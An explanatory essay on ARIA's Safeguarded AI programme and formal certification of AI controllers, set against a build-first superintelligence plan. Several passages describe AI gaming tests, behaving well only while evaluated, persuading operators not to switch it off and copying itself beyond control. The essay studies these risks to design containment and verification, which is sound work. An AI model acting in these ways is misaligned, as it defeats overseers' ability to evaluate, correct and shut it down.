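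Electricity grids, mobile phone networks and supply chains fit this description well. Dalrymple's longer list included medical devices, air traffic control, clinical trials and the spread of infectious diseases. These are sensible choices for a demonstration, but the criteria select fields where a proof is feasible and profitable, which aren't always the fields where AI is most dangerous. A proof would be hard to produce for the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, because it needs a model of much of biology. Dalrymple also didn't expect much demand for guarantees in entertainment, media, advertising and sales, where unverified general AI can spread without them.

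### How the programme changed course

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. The Next Web reported in April 2024 that the agency planned to demonstrate a proof of concept in one domain by the programme's end. The theorists started first. ARIA had planned to bring in the application teams last, but after public feedback it moved them up to second so that they could learn early what users needed.

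ARIA planned to give the largest award, £18 million or about 30% of the total, to one non-profit organisation with strong security and governance for work on the machine-learning strand. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would more likely than not reject every team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed that they should. ARIA put the money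 into the tooling strand instead.

This was a reasonable bet for finding proofs. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. Without special training, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, a more general language for mathematical proofs. But the machine-learning strand also required an experiment showing that a certified controller could outperform an uncertified one. Better general-purpose models make that experiment easier but don't remove the need to run it.

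Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would now do much of the training themselves. ARIA would release its tools for free, and the companies could use them to set their models tasks such as writing a firewall and proving it correct. A model can cheat on ordinary software tests by writing code that works only for those tests, but cheating a proof checker is much harder. The arrangement saves ARIA money but makes the programme dependent on companies whose main products have no safety proofs.

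Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications strand, which would have funded certified AI for physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the strand was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense if developers might hold back high-risk models from general release, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved that hypothesis. Teams already working on physical applications could finish their first phase, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

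Faster progress helped the programme by making proofs easier to produce, but hurt it by giving the public powerful unverified AI before certified AI was ready to compete.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. Ammann's new thesis, published in May 2026, gave a second reason for the change besides the pace of progress: a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

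### Tools and cybersecurity

Ammann wants software in which large numbers of AI agents can build formal models and proofs together. Today's proof tools are designed for humans working on one file at a time. Agents in the planned system would work on separate copies of a shared database and merge their results, and the database could reject any new entry that lacks a valid proof. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

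As AI takes over the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore studies how to show reviewers the odd cases and hidden assumptions in a formal document. Ammann hopes that a small team could then supervise a much larger group of agents. One open question in the thesis is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, since people would still rely on AI to help write and understand the specifications.

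The first application is cybersecurity. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, invited teams to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. ARIA planned to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each, and another team £2–3 million to try to break what they built. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

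ARIA chose this field partly because AI was making attacks cheaper. Proofs are also easier here than in a hospital or a power station, because an attack over a network consists of data sent to a program, and in principle a formal description can cover everything the program might do in response. The main obstacle has been labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one line per person per day. ARIA wants to find out whether AI can reduce that labour enough to make such proofs practical for widely used software. The attacking team's job is to look for gaps in the specifications, like the one Rivest found in Rabin's.

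By October 2026 ARIA had funded eight projects, one more than the maximum number of teams in its original call. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In November the agency was still accepting proposals from more building teams, according to its *Funding* page.

In the 2024 plan, a gatekeeper certifies an AI system that keeps making decisions, such as the one ordering medicines. This work instead verifies ordinary software, such as a firewall, that an AI helped to write, and the AI is no longer involved once the software is finished. Even an excellent proof about that software doesn't show that anyone can certify an AI's behaviour in the physical world.

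### What is left of the original roadmap

The tooling strand has continued and expanded. It originally included 22 theory projects that were jointly meant to define the formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs in a single document about as long as a dissertation. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of them as active and seven as closed. Other teams are building the database and the interfaces for human reviewers, or studying how affected groups should decide what risk is acceptable.

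The machine-learning strand is gone, so no one has yet run the test Dalrymple designed for the claim that certified AI can't compete. The applications strand continues under a new name and works mostly on software. Its earlier teams began to explore physical fields, including medicine supply chains, but ARIA has no open call to put a certified AI in charge of a physical system.

Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as targets for when the tools are mature, and has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. That would leave little time, since the programme is due to finish at the end of that year. Ammann expects the most important uses to come afterwards, from researchers and companies that take up the tools.

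## What each plan has to prove

Nobody has yet put a certified AI in charge of an electricity grid, but it is already possible to write down what a proof about one would have to establish. For the domain-by-domain plan, the proposition might be:

> Starting from any condition that the model of this grid allows, this controller has less than a one in 10,000 chance, over the next year, of harming someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

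The build-first plan needs something like this instead:

> From launch onwards, whatever happens, this AI and every later version of it will act in ways that are good for humanity, with a probability high enough to justify the launch.

| | Grid controller | Sovereign AI |
|---|---|---|
| System | One fixed controller, with its monitor and backup | The AI and everything it later turns itself into |
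| Environment | One grid, within stated limits on demand, weather and equipment failures | The whole world, including people, rivals and technology the AI invents |
| Period | A fixed term, after which the certificate expires | Open-ended |
| Harms | Injuries from listed causes, such as a blackout | Anything bad for humanity, including the loss of a good future |
| Probability | A number chosen in advance | No agreed number |

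Researchers have no generally accepted formal version of the sovereign's proposition. MIRI expected to prove only part of it, that the AI's internal structure would preserve its goals while it rewrote itself. Even with that proof, MIRI would have to argue informally that the goals are the right ones and that an AI with the right goals won't make a disastrous mistake about the world.

Proving the whole proposition would take a specification and a world model of the most ambitious kinds. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. They also rank world models, and at the top of that scale the proof needs no model because it holds in every possible world. A sovereign can't be proven safe this way, because in some possible worlds every available action ends in disaster. Its builders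 would need a model that excludes those worlds but not the real one.

Even a small constant risk of catastrophe adds up over an open-ended period. At 0.1% per century, the total risk reaches 63% over a thousand centuries and keeps rising towards certainty. The total stays small only if the risk per century keeps falling, for example by half each century, which would keep the total below 0.2% forever. The builders would therefore have to show that the AI keeps getting safer. A grid operator can accept a constant risk because the certificate expires and the operator can withdraw the controller.

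The same probability also means very different things in the two cases. A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800,000 deaths on average. But someone who expects that an unsafe AI will otherwise kill everyone might accept much worse odds, as Nesov did in the argument with Legg.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The limit of one in 10,000 comes from Dalrymple's sample specification, which in slightly simplified notation is

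P(for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω)) < 10⁻⁴.

Here ω stands for one possible outcome of everything left to chance, such as the weather, equipment failures and when people switch on their kettles. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI controller and once without it. The proof has to bound the total probability of the cases where at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. As in the medicine example, "nothing" means keeping the existing system, here the grid's current controller.

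A controller can reduce harm overall and still fail this test, because the people it saves don't make up for the people it hurts. Suppose that, out of a million equally likely futures, blackouts hurt people in 300 with the existing controller and in 200 with the AI. If those 200 are all among the original 300, and the same people get hurt, the AI has harmed nobody by this definition. But if they are 200 different futures, the AI's counterfactual harm is 200 in a million, twice the limit, even though it has cut the number of harmful futures by a third.

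The formula also treats a blackout that hurts one person the same as one that hurts a million, and it doesn't specify a time period. A limit of one in 10,000 is fairly strict if it applies per year, but if it applies per day, it allows a risk of about 3.6% over a year. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps the comparison with doing nothing but doesn't set a number.

### A certificate for a grid controller

The equations that describe a grid don't include harm, so the proof needs two stages. The first shows that the grid stays within certain physical limits, and engineers have good tools for this. The second shows that while the grid stays within those limits, the controller doesn't hurt anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

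The state of a grid includes its frequency, the voltage at each connection point (called a bus), and the power flowing along each line. Frequency reflects the balance between supply and demand. When people draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal value, which is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Lines that carry too much power overheat.

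*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) defines the safe region as within 0.5 Hz of the normal frequency and between 95% and 105% of the normal voltage. Protective equipment may start disconnecting parts of the grid when it leaves this region, which can set off further disconnections and then a blackout. Engineers currently check controllers mostly by simulating a handful of possible failures.

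The proof must also assume limits on the disturbances, because no controller can cope with losing every power station at once. If those limits are too narrow, they leave out real accidents. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost more generation within moments than its grid operator's reserves could cover. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and more than a million customers lost power.

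Control engineers use two main kinds of certificate. The first, a Lyapunov function, gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. The number is zero when the grid is in balance and positive otherwise. If the controller makes the number fall at every step, the grid must return to balance, and engineers can prove this without calculating the path it takes.

A barrier function shows that the grid never leaves the safe region. It is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. For frequency, Albustami and colleagues use a function that amounts to

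h = 0.5² − x²,

where x is the number of hertz above or below normal. The controller must not let h fall faster than some multiple of its current value. If that multiple is one per second, a grid that is 0.2 Hz below normal may lose frequency at up to about 0.5 Hz per second. At 0.4 Hz below normal, the limit is 0.11 Hz per second, and at 0.49 Hz below, it is 0.01. At the edge the frequency may not fall at all, so it can't cross. To certify the controller, engineers have to prove that it can obey this speed limit in every safe state and under every permitted disturbance.

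Real generators respond with a delay, because a command has to move a valve and then a turbine before it affects the frequency. Albustami and colleagues therefore use conditions that account for effects further ahead. Their safety filter checks each command from the grid's existing controller and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the conditions. The filter works the same way regardless of how the controller produces its commands, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody understands.

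They also calculated in advance a region guaranteed to contain every path the grid could take, and used this to certify two standard test systems, the larger with 39 buses. However, the mathematics applies only between the moments when equipment reaches a hard limit or switches on or off, and many such moments occur as a blackout develops.

If the filter can't find a safe command, or a monitor detects readings that don't fit the model, a backup controller has to take over, because turning the grid off wouldn't make it safe. The backup might return to conventional controls and, if the frequency kept falling, cut off some districts to save the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a backup a smaller specification, such as only that the grid won't collapse, which depends on weaker assumptions. But cutting off a district could hurt someone who relies on a ventilator at home. If the existing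 controller would have kept the power on there, that harm counts towards the one in 10,000.

### Neural networks in power systems

Ammann's thesis warns that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It proposes training another network to act as a Lyapunov function or similar certificate, and checking the result with a small trusted program. Researchers have had some success with certificates for neural networks in power systems, but have so far proved much less than the grid proposition requires.

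In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to steady a small local grid by drawing extra power from its wind turbines. The training forced the network to satisfy a Lyapunov condition. The resulting stability guarantee covers a simplified linear model with four variables: the speed of a diesel generator, its engine power, its valve position and the speed of a wind turbine.

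They then simulated the controller on a detailed 33-node grid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. After a sudden power shortfall of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network and about 59.5 Hz with it. The safety limit was 59.5 Hz, so the controller worked in this test, but simulating a few disturbances doesn't prove that it would work for all of them.

The experiments also show why stability and safety need separate certificates. A simpler controller, trained without a stability condition, kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then began to swing out of control. The neural network had a stability certificate, but on the four-variable model it let some dips go slightly past the limit.

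Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks for much larger grids but an easier task. These networks choose economical generator settings rather than controlling the grid from second to second. The largest test grid has 793 buses, and its network has three hidden layers of 250 neurons each. A verifier calculated how far the voltage at any bus could go outside its limits, for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values.

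With ordinary training, the guaranteed limit on this error was 53 times the normal voltage, which is useless. When Giraud and colleagues penalized bad worst cases during training, the limit fell to 0.35 times the normal voltage, but the whole safe band in Albustami and colleagues' definition spans only 0.1 times the normal voltage.

Testing gave the opposite ranking. On 5,000 test cases, the worst voltage error was 0.01 for the ordinary network and 0.05 for the one with the better guarantee. The true worst-case errors may be much smaller than the guaranteed limits, because the verifier calculates only an upper limit and had little time to refine it. Still, someone who relied on the tests would have chosen the network with a much weaker guarantee.

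Larger systems will be harder to verify. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that checking a common type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a method that formally verifies only small grids and tests medium-sized ones, on the reasoning that success at both makes a guarantee for the medium-sized grids almost certain. That inference may be reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the guarantee holds.

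Even specialists in verifying neural networks still practise on small problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the Lyapunov problem concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions, and a small neural network stands in for the drone's physics.

Verification may also have a limit that faster computers can't remove. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), any fixed and sound verification system will fail on some cases because those cases contain more information than the system can handle. Grid engineers can avoid such cases by choosing a simpler controller, but a sovereign that keeps redesigning itself might eventually become too complex for the proof system its builders used.

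### Where a domain ends

These certificates belong to the first stage of the proof, which shows that physical quantities stay within limits. The second stage has to rule out harm from a controller that respects those limits. Dalrymple wants world models to cover every causal pathway by which an AI system may cause harm, and some of those pathways extend beyond the grid.

Suppose an AI controller leaves a very wide safety margin on its transmission lines. Cheap wind power can't reach the cities, so gas plants run instead and electricity prices rise. The frequency, voltages and line flows stay within their limits, but somebody turns off the heating to save money and falls ill. If that person would have stayed well under the existing controller, the specification counts the illness as harm from the AI.

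Britain has roughly 28 million households. To keep the chance of harming anyone in a country that size below one in 10,000, the added risk per household would have to stay below about four in a trillion. No public health study could measure a risk that small. Even a rough estimate would need a model of incomes, housing, illness and welfare payments.

The practical solution is to leave prices to a regulator and limit the specification to blackouts and damaged equipment. Engineers certify other machines this way. The maker of a boiler's safety valve, for example, doesn't have to prove that heating is affordable. But the certificate then covers only part of what people mean by safety. A certified controller could still raise prices deliberately, for instance because its training rewarded it for increasing the grid company's revenue.

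A cyberattack undermines the first stage as well. The barrier argument assumes that sensors report the true frequency and that equipment receives the commands the controller sends. An attacker inside the network can falsify both the readings and the commands. An attacker could also take over thousands of electric car chargers and switch them on together, which would violate Albustami and colleagues' assumption that demand changes smoothly.

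To cover such attacks, the world model has to include the controller's software and the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. They describe a proposal to build everything from components that each have their own proof, including every sensor, memory device and processor. That would be an enormous project, and a complete model would also have to cover attacks through people, such as stealing passwords or bribing technicians, which are harder to model than machines.

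The comparison with doing nothing is difficult here too. If the old controller had no internet connection, an attack over the internet counts as harm from the AI, unless the attackers would have caused the same blackout another way. The world model has to predict what the attackers would do both with the AI and without it. A probability based on past accidents, such as lightning strikes, doesn't help because an attacker can choose the worst possible moment.

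The controller can also influence the people who operate the grid. If it handles every emergency for a year, they may be slow to deal with one themselves, which would weaken the backup. If it explains its decisions in words, it might also persuade them not to switch it off.

A world model can allow for a range of human behaviour, but the range is hard to choose. If the model allows operators to do anything, including disabling the protective equipment, no controller would pass. If it assumes they always follow the rulebook, it leaves out the controller's influence on them. Operators may also help write the next world model and specification, so a controller that affects their judgement could affect the standard it has to meet. Tracing that influence further would add managers, regulators and voters to the grid's world model, which would then start to resemble the sovereign's.

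Designers can prevent much of this by limiting what the controller can do. The network that Kamal and colleagues built takes in four measurements and sends out one power signal, so it has almost no way to persuade anybody. Designers could also keep a controller off public networks and give it no role in the electricity market. But these restrictions can make a controller less useful. For example, one that can't communicate with operators can't warn them about a fault it has noticed. General-purpose models are the hardest systems to confine to one domain because they can read, talk and act in many different ways, which is also largely why they are useful.

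In reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger to humanity, and that if this is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. But that model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read, and a gatekeeper needs one that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both highly accurate and understandable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. A grid operator without a good enough model can use a more limited controller, but a sovereign has to act in the whole world to do its job.

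## Proving safety once before launch or at every deployment

In repeated certification, each system, such as a grid controller, gets its own proof for a fixed term, and engineers have to produce another when the term ends or something important changes. A sovereign AI needs a one-shot proof, which its builders finish before launch and which covers everything the AI will ever do.

The build-first plan would also involve proofs after launch, because Yudkowsky hoped the AI would prove each rewrite of its own code correct. But the AI would write and check those proofs itself. If its builders had given it a slightly wrong goal, every rewrite would preserve that goal, and nobody outside could reject the next version.

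### Room for mistakes

With a one-shot proof, the world model and the specification both have to be right at launch. Suppose the builders are 90% sure of each, and errors in the two are independent. Then they can be only 81% sure of the result, even if the proof is flawless. The shutdown button that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt couldn't design would have let the builders stop the AI and try again.

Repeated certification can tolerate mistakes if people notice each failure, survive it, and learn something that applies to the next system. Bridges met these conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers had time to develop the theory because a collapse is easy to notice and leaves other bridges standing.

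For some certified AI systems, as for a sovereign, the first proof has to be right. A certified system for screening DNA orders might let through the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, and nobody might notice until people fell ill. If the outbreak were bad enough, a better certificate afterwards would be little use. A blackout is easier to recover from and learn from, because it is obvious, the power comes back, and investigators can trace which equipment disconnected first. People would learn very little from some other failures, because closing a gap that an attacker found in one specification doesn't show where the next attacker will look.

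### Yudkowsky's argument about new contexts

In the 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky explained why he didn't expect thousands of tests beforehand to make the one-shot launch of a superintelligence safer. He told Steinhardt that he did trust statistical guarantees "to do what the guarantee actually says." If 1,000 independent trials under the same conditions all succeeded, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

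A figure like that comes from the same reasoning as drawing 1,001 balls from a well-mixed barrel. If exactly one of the drawn balls is bad, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last is 1 in 1,001. If two or more are bad, at least one must be among the first thousand. So the chance of drawing a thousand good balls and then a bad one is at most 1 in 1,001, whatever the barrel contains.

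Past successes don't show that an AI will be safe if it then operates under different conditions. Yudkowsky said this problem applies to an AI that has worked 10,000 times in simulation and then acts in the real world. He was especially worried about self-modification, but he also expected superintelligent operation to change many conditions that had stayed constant during testing.

Steinhardt doubted that a policy that had succeeded 10,000 times would suddenly suggest something terrible. He pointed out that the brain doesn't depend on any single part for every decision and keeps working if you remove a piece. Yudkowsky replied that brains can handle the kinds of variation they evolved with and a bit more, and gave high-fructose corn syrup as an example of something outside that range. Steinhardt said people "don't go that haywire" in a modern environment. That is true, but people can't rewrite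 their own brains, so their robustness is weak evidence about a machine that can rewrite itself.

Yudkowsky said he would happily take a real guarantee of 99.999% instead of certainty, but he didn't believe that testing could reach even 90%. Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the robot was too easy a case, because its designers could rely on it working in a very restricted environment.

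Proofs have a similar weakness. They cover every case in the world model but none outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. The advantage of a proof is that its assumptions are written down, whereas nobody can list everything that 10,000 simulations had in common. Engineers can therefore check whether electricity demand, for example, is still within the range the proof assumes.

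Supporters of repeated certification can also propose deploying in stages to avoid a sudden jump. An operator might first let a controller advise engineers, then let it run one district, and then a whole region. This works well for a narrow controller, because engineers can work out most of the differences between a district and a region, and the controller gains no new kinds of action.

Deploying an AI in stages is a weaker safeguard once the AI can distinguish a test from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a system could behave well only while people are evaluating it. Success at one stage would then be poor evidence about the next. If the AI can also prevent people from returning to an earlier stage, for instance by copying itself to computers they don't control, the stages no longer protect anyone.

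*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 paper, gives an approximate upper limit for the approach. The approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to deal with directly, because it could manipulate people, escape, or improve itself, but that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Developers would keep such an AI in secure containment and use only outputs that pass verification. An AI beyond the limit could act through physics missing from everybody's world model. A superintelligent sovereign would probably be beyond it, and because a sovereign acts on its own authority, its builders couldn't rely on stages or containment.

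### How small risks add up

Repeated certification has a statistical problem of its own. A limit of one in 10,000 sounds strict for one system, but with 1,000 deployments it allows a total risk of up to

1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1, or 10%.

If 1,000 systems each have a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, the sum of the separate chances. This limit holds whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance is about 9.5%. If all the systems share the same flaw and nothing else can go wrong, it may be as low as 0.01%, but then they all fail together.

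| Deployments | Highest total risk at one in 10,000 each | Limit for each that keeps the total within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Renewals count too. If the limit applies per year, 1,000 systems running for ten years need 10,000 certificates. Limits of one in 10,000 on each certificate add up to one, so together they no longer rule anything out.

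Whether a total risk of 10% is acceptable depends on the harm. A 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 grid controllers ever injures somebody would be excellent, but the same chance that at least one of 1,000 systems ever starts a pandemic would be intolerable. A regulator would therefore need separate risk budgets for different harms, with much tighter limits for catastrophes.

It would also have to set those limits without knowing how many deployments there will be. One solution is to give each deployment a smaller share of the budget than the one before. If the budget is 1%, the nth deployment could receive 1% divided by n(n + 1). The first gets 0.5%, the second about 0.17%, and the thousandth about one in 100 million. The total never exceeds 1%, however many deployments follow. But a company that arrives late has to meet a far stricter standard than one that arrived early, even if its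 product is no more dangerous.

Experience can't easily confirm that systems meet such limits. A thousand deployments without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 deployments without a failure. Regulators would therefore have to rely on the proofs, which depend on the world models behind them. Suppose one world model in a hundred contains a serious error. Among 1,000 systems with separate models, about ten would have guarantees that can't be trusted. Tightening the proven limit from one in 10,000 to one in ten million wouldn't change that number.

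### What puts a certificate out of date

A proof links one AI system, one world model and one specification, and a change to any of them can invalidate it.

Retraining a neural network produces a new mathematical function, and the old proof doesn't apply to it even if the two networks behave identically in every test. This is usually the easiest change to handle, because the world model and the specification stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once both exist and the verification methods work at scale, certifying another system will cost much less. Developers who depend on thorough testing have to repeat most of the work for every new system.

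Changes in the environment are harder to handle. When households install solar panels or a power station closes, engineers have to update the model of the grid before they can trust any proof that uses it. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple listed keeping such models up to date as a separate possible application for AI.

The specification may change because an accident reveals a gap or because the public will no longer accept the old level of risk. Dalrymple wanted people to revise specifications to address such shortfalls and to decide anew on each deployment. A controller that has worked without trouble for years can fail to meet a stricter specification, and its operator then needs an interim replacement.

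Someone also has to confirm that the certificate belongs to the version that is running. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as an open problem for regulators and for companies that use one another's components. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering.

Certificates can expire even if nothing obvious has changed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should shut down or enter a safe mode at the end of its term unless it passes verification again. Shorter terms make each proof easier, but they don't reduce the total risk by themselves. The system in the earlier example, which acts once a minute, had about a 59% chance of a year without a modelling error. With monthly certificates, it has a 95.7% chance of a month without one, which over twelve months is still about 59%. Shorter terms reduce the total risk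 only if people use one month's data to correct the model before the next.

### Checking while the system runs

Engineers can avoid some of this work by checking decisions during operation, as Dalrymple suggested for the gatekeeper. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, the simplex architecture. The machine normally runs under a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, while a monitor checks for approaching danger and a backup controller takes over when necessary. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

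In the original design, engineers have to prove the backup controller safe in advance, which is difficult for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to do without that proof. They check each backup plan just before the machine might need it:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
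2. The backup controller plans a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain. A self-driving car might pull over and stop.
3. A decision module calculates where the sequence could lead under every disturbance the model allows.
4. If all the outcomes are safe, the module stores the sequence as its new backup plan and carries out the first command. If they aren't, or if the calculation takes too long, it carries out the next command from the plan it already had.

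The machine starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers produce nonsense. A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that if the main controller never makes an unrecoverable move, and the other two parts work as well as possible, the main controller stays in charge throughout.

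A test of the design simulated groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With the decision module, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

The design greatly reduces re-certification work, because developers can replace either controller without writing a new safety proof. They still have to certify the decision module and update its model when the environment changes. The monitoring software that Dalrymple wanted can help, though it can't detect a change that no sensor measures. In Ammann's thesis, developers would certify the main controller, monitor and backup as a single system.

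Black-box simplex also needs a state in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. A car can park. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross until a person intervenes, though they can do this only for a limited time. A power grid has no equivalent of parking, so its engineers would have to prove that some simpler way of running it stays safe. For an AI that talks to the public or has access to the internet, there may be no backup plan, because no sequence of commands can make people forget a persuasive message or reliably remove a copy of the AI from somebody else's computer.

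### What a proof costs in 2026

Even with these savings, the domain-by-domain plan needs many proofs, and until recently each one took a great deal of skilled labour. For example, 15 people took six years to put the proof of the odd-order theorem, a major result about the mathematics of symmetry, into a form that a computer could check, according to the Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026).

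That theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In a November 2024 discussion in the Lean Community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a user of the proof language Lean called it hopeless to get humans to formalize the whole proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI. In September 2026, a researcher whose team had used AI to formalize four of the proof's theorems in about seven months still thought the complete formalization was a very long way off.

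A Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups arrived the next month. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that needed fixing, and many small mistakes. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the team had to work around a faulty argument for one major theorem by taking a different route. Nine days later Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

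AI had already formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days, when people had expected it to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task, who said the result reveals nothing about mathematics but everything about what formalization can now do.

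These projects mostly translated arguments that people had already written, whereas a new grid controller has no published proof to follow. But the agents also repaired broken arguments, and Axiom's project produced a new result in group theory. The work of writing proofs is clearly becoming a much smaller obstacle to certifying AI, though some properties of neural networks may remain hard to prove however much effort is available.

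The world model is harder to check than the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that its proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem fits in one sentence: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that the formal statement has this meaning. In a proof about a power grid, the statement also includes a model of the grid, with thousands of measured quantities and assumptions about weather, equipment and people. Lean can find a false step in the reasoning about that model, but it can't detect that a cable has less capacity than the model assumes.

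Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, pointed out that engineers on the *Perseverance* mission to Mars had a guarantee that the lander's software would run correctly, but none that the lander would reach the ground safely. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. The paper replies that AI can help there too, provided that people still audit the models.

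Proofs that are quick to produce can still expose some bad models. If a model contains a contradiction, every statement about it has a valid proof, including the claim that the system is safe. Reviewers can check for contradictions by asking an AI to prove something absurd, such as that an incubator's heater never warms the air. They can also change one assumption at a time and see which proofs fail, work that could have taken people months for each variation.

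Faster provers help repeated certification more than a one-shot proof, because nobody can use them to prove a sovereign safe until someone states formally what the proof should establish. A grid operator with a good model of its grid could soon redo every proof overnight after a new solar farm connects, though someone would still have to measure how the solar farm behaves.

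## How fast AI advances and which plan that favours

Both plans depend on how fast AI advances, which can mean three things. The arrival date is when AI reaches roughly human ability. The length of takeoff is how long AI then takes to get far beyond it. The lead is how far the best project is ahead of the next one. These can vary separately. For example, AI could reach human ability in 2027 but take another twenty years to become superintelligent.

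The build-first plan needs a lead that covers the extra time the team spends on safety and the time its AI needs after launch to become able to stop rivals. Suppose the team is six months ahead and spends three of them on safety. If its AI can stop every rival within a month of launch, the plan works with two months to spare. If takeoff is slow and the AI needs a year, a rival launches nine months before the team's AI is ready. So the plan needs a fast takeoff inside one project. It also needs superintelligence to arrive late, because the team has to finish its proof before anyone can build a superintelligence without one.

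The domain-by-domain plan needs takeoff to last several times as long as it takes to certify a system, so that certified systems can spread and engineers can learn from one round before the next. No company or country needs a lead, and a large one could do harm because whoever held it could ignore the rules. AGI arriving early is a problem if the tools and laws aren't ready, but *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it could help if takeoff is slow, because today's few leading companies, mostly Western, may find it easier to coordinate than whoever would replace them.

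| | Build-first plan | Domain-by-domain plan |
|---|---|---|
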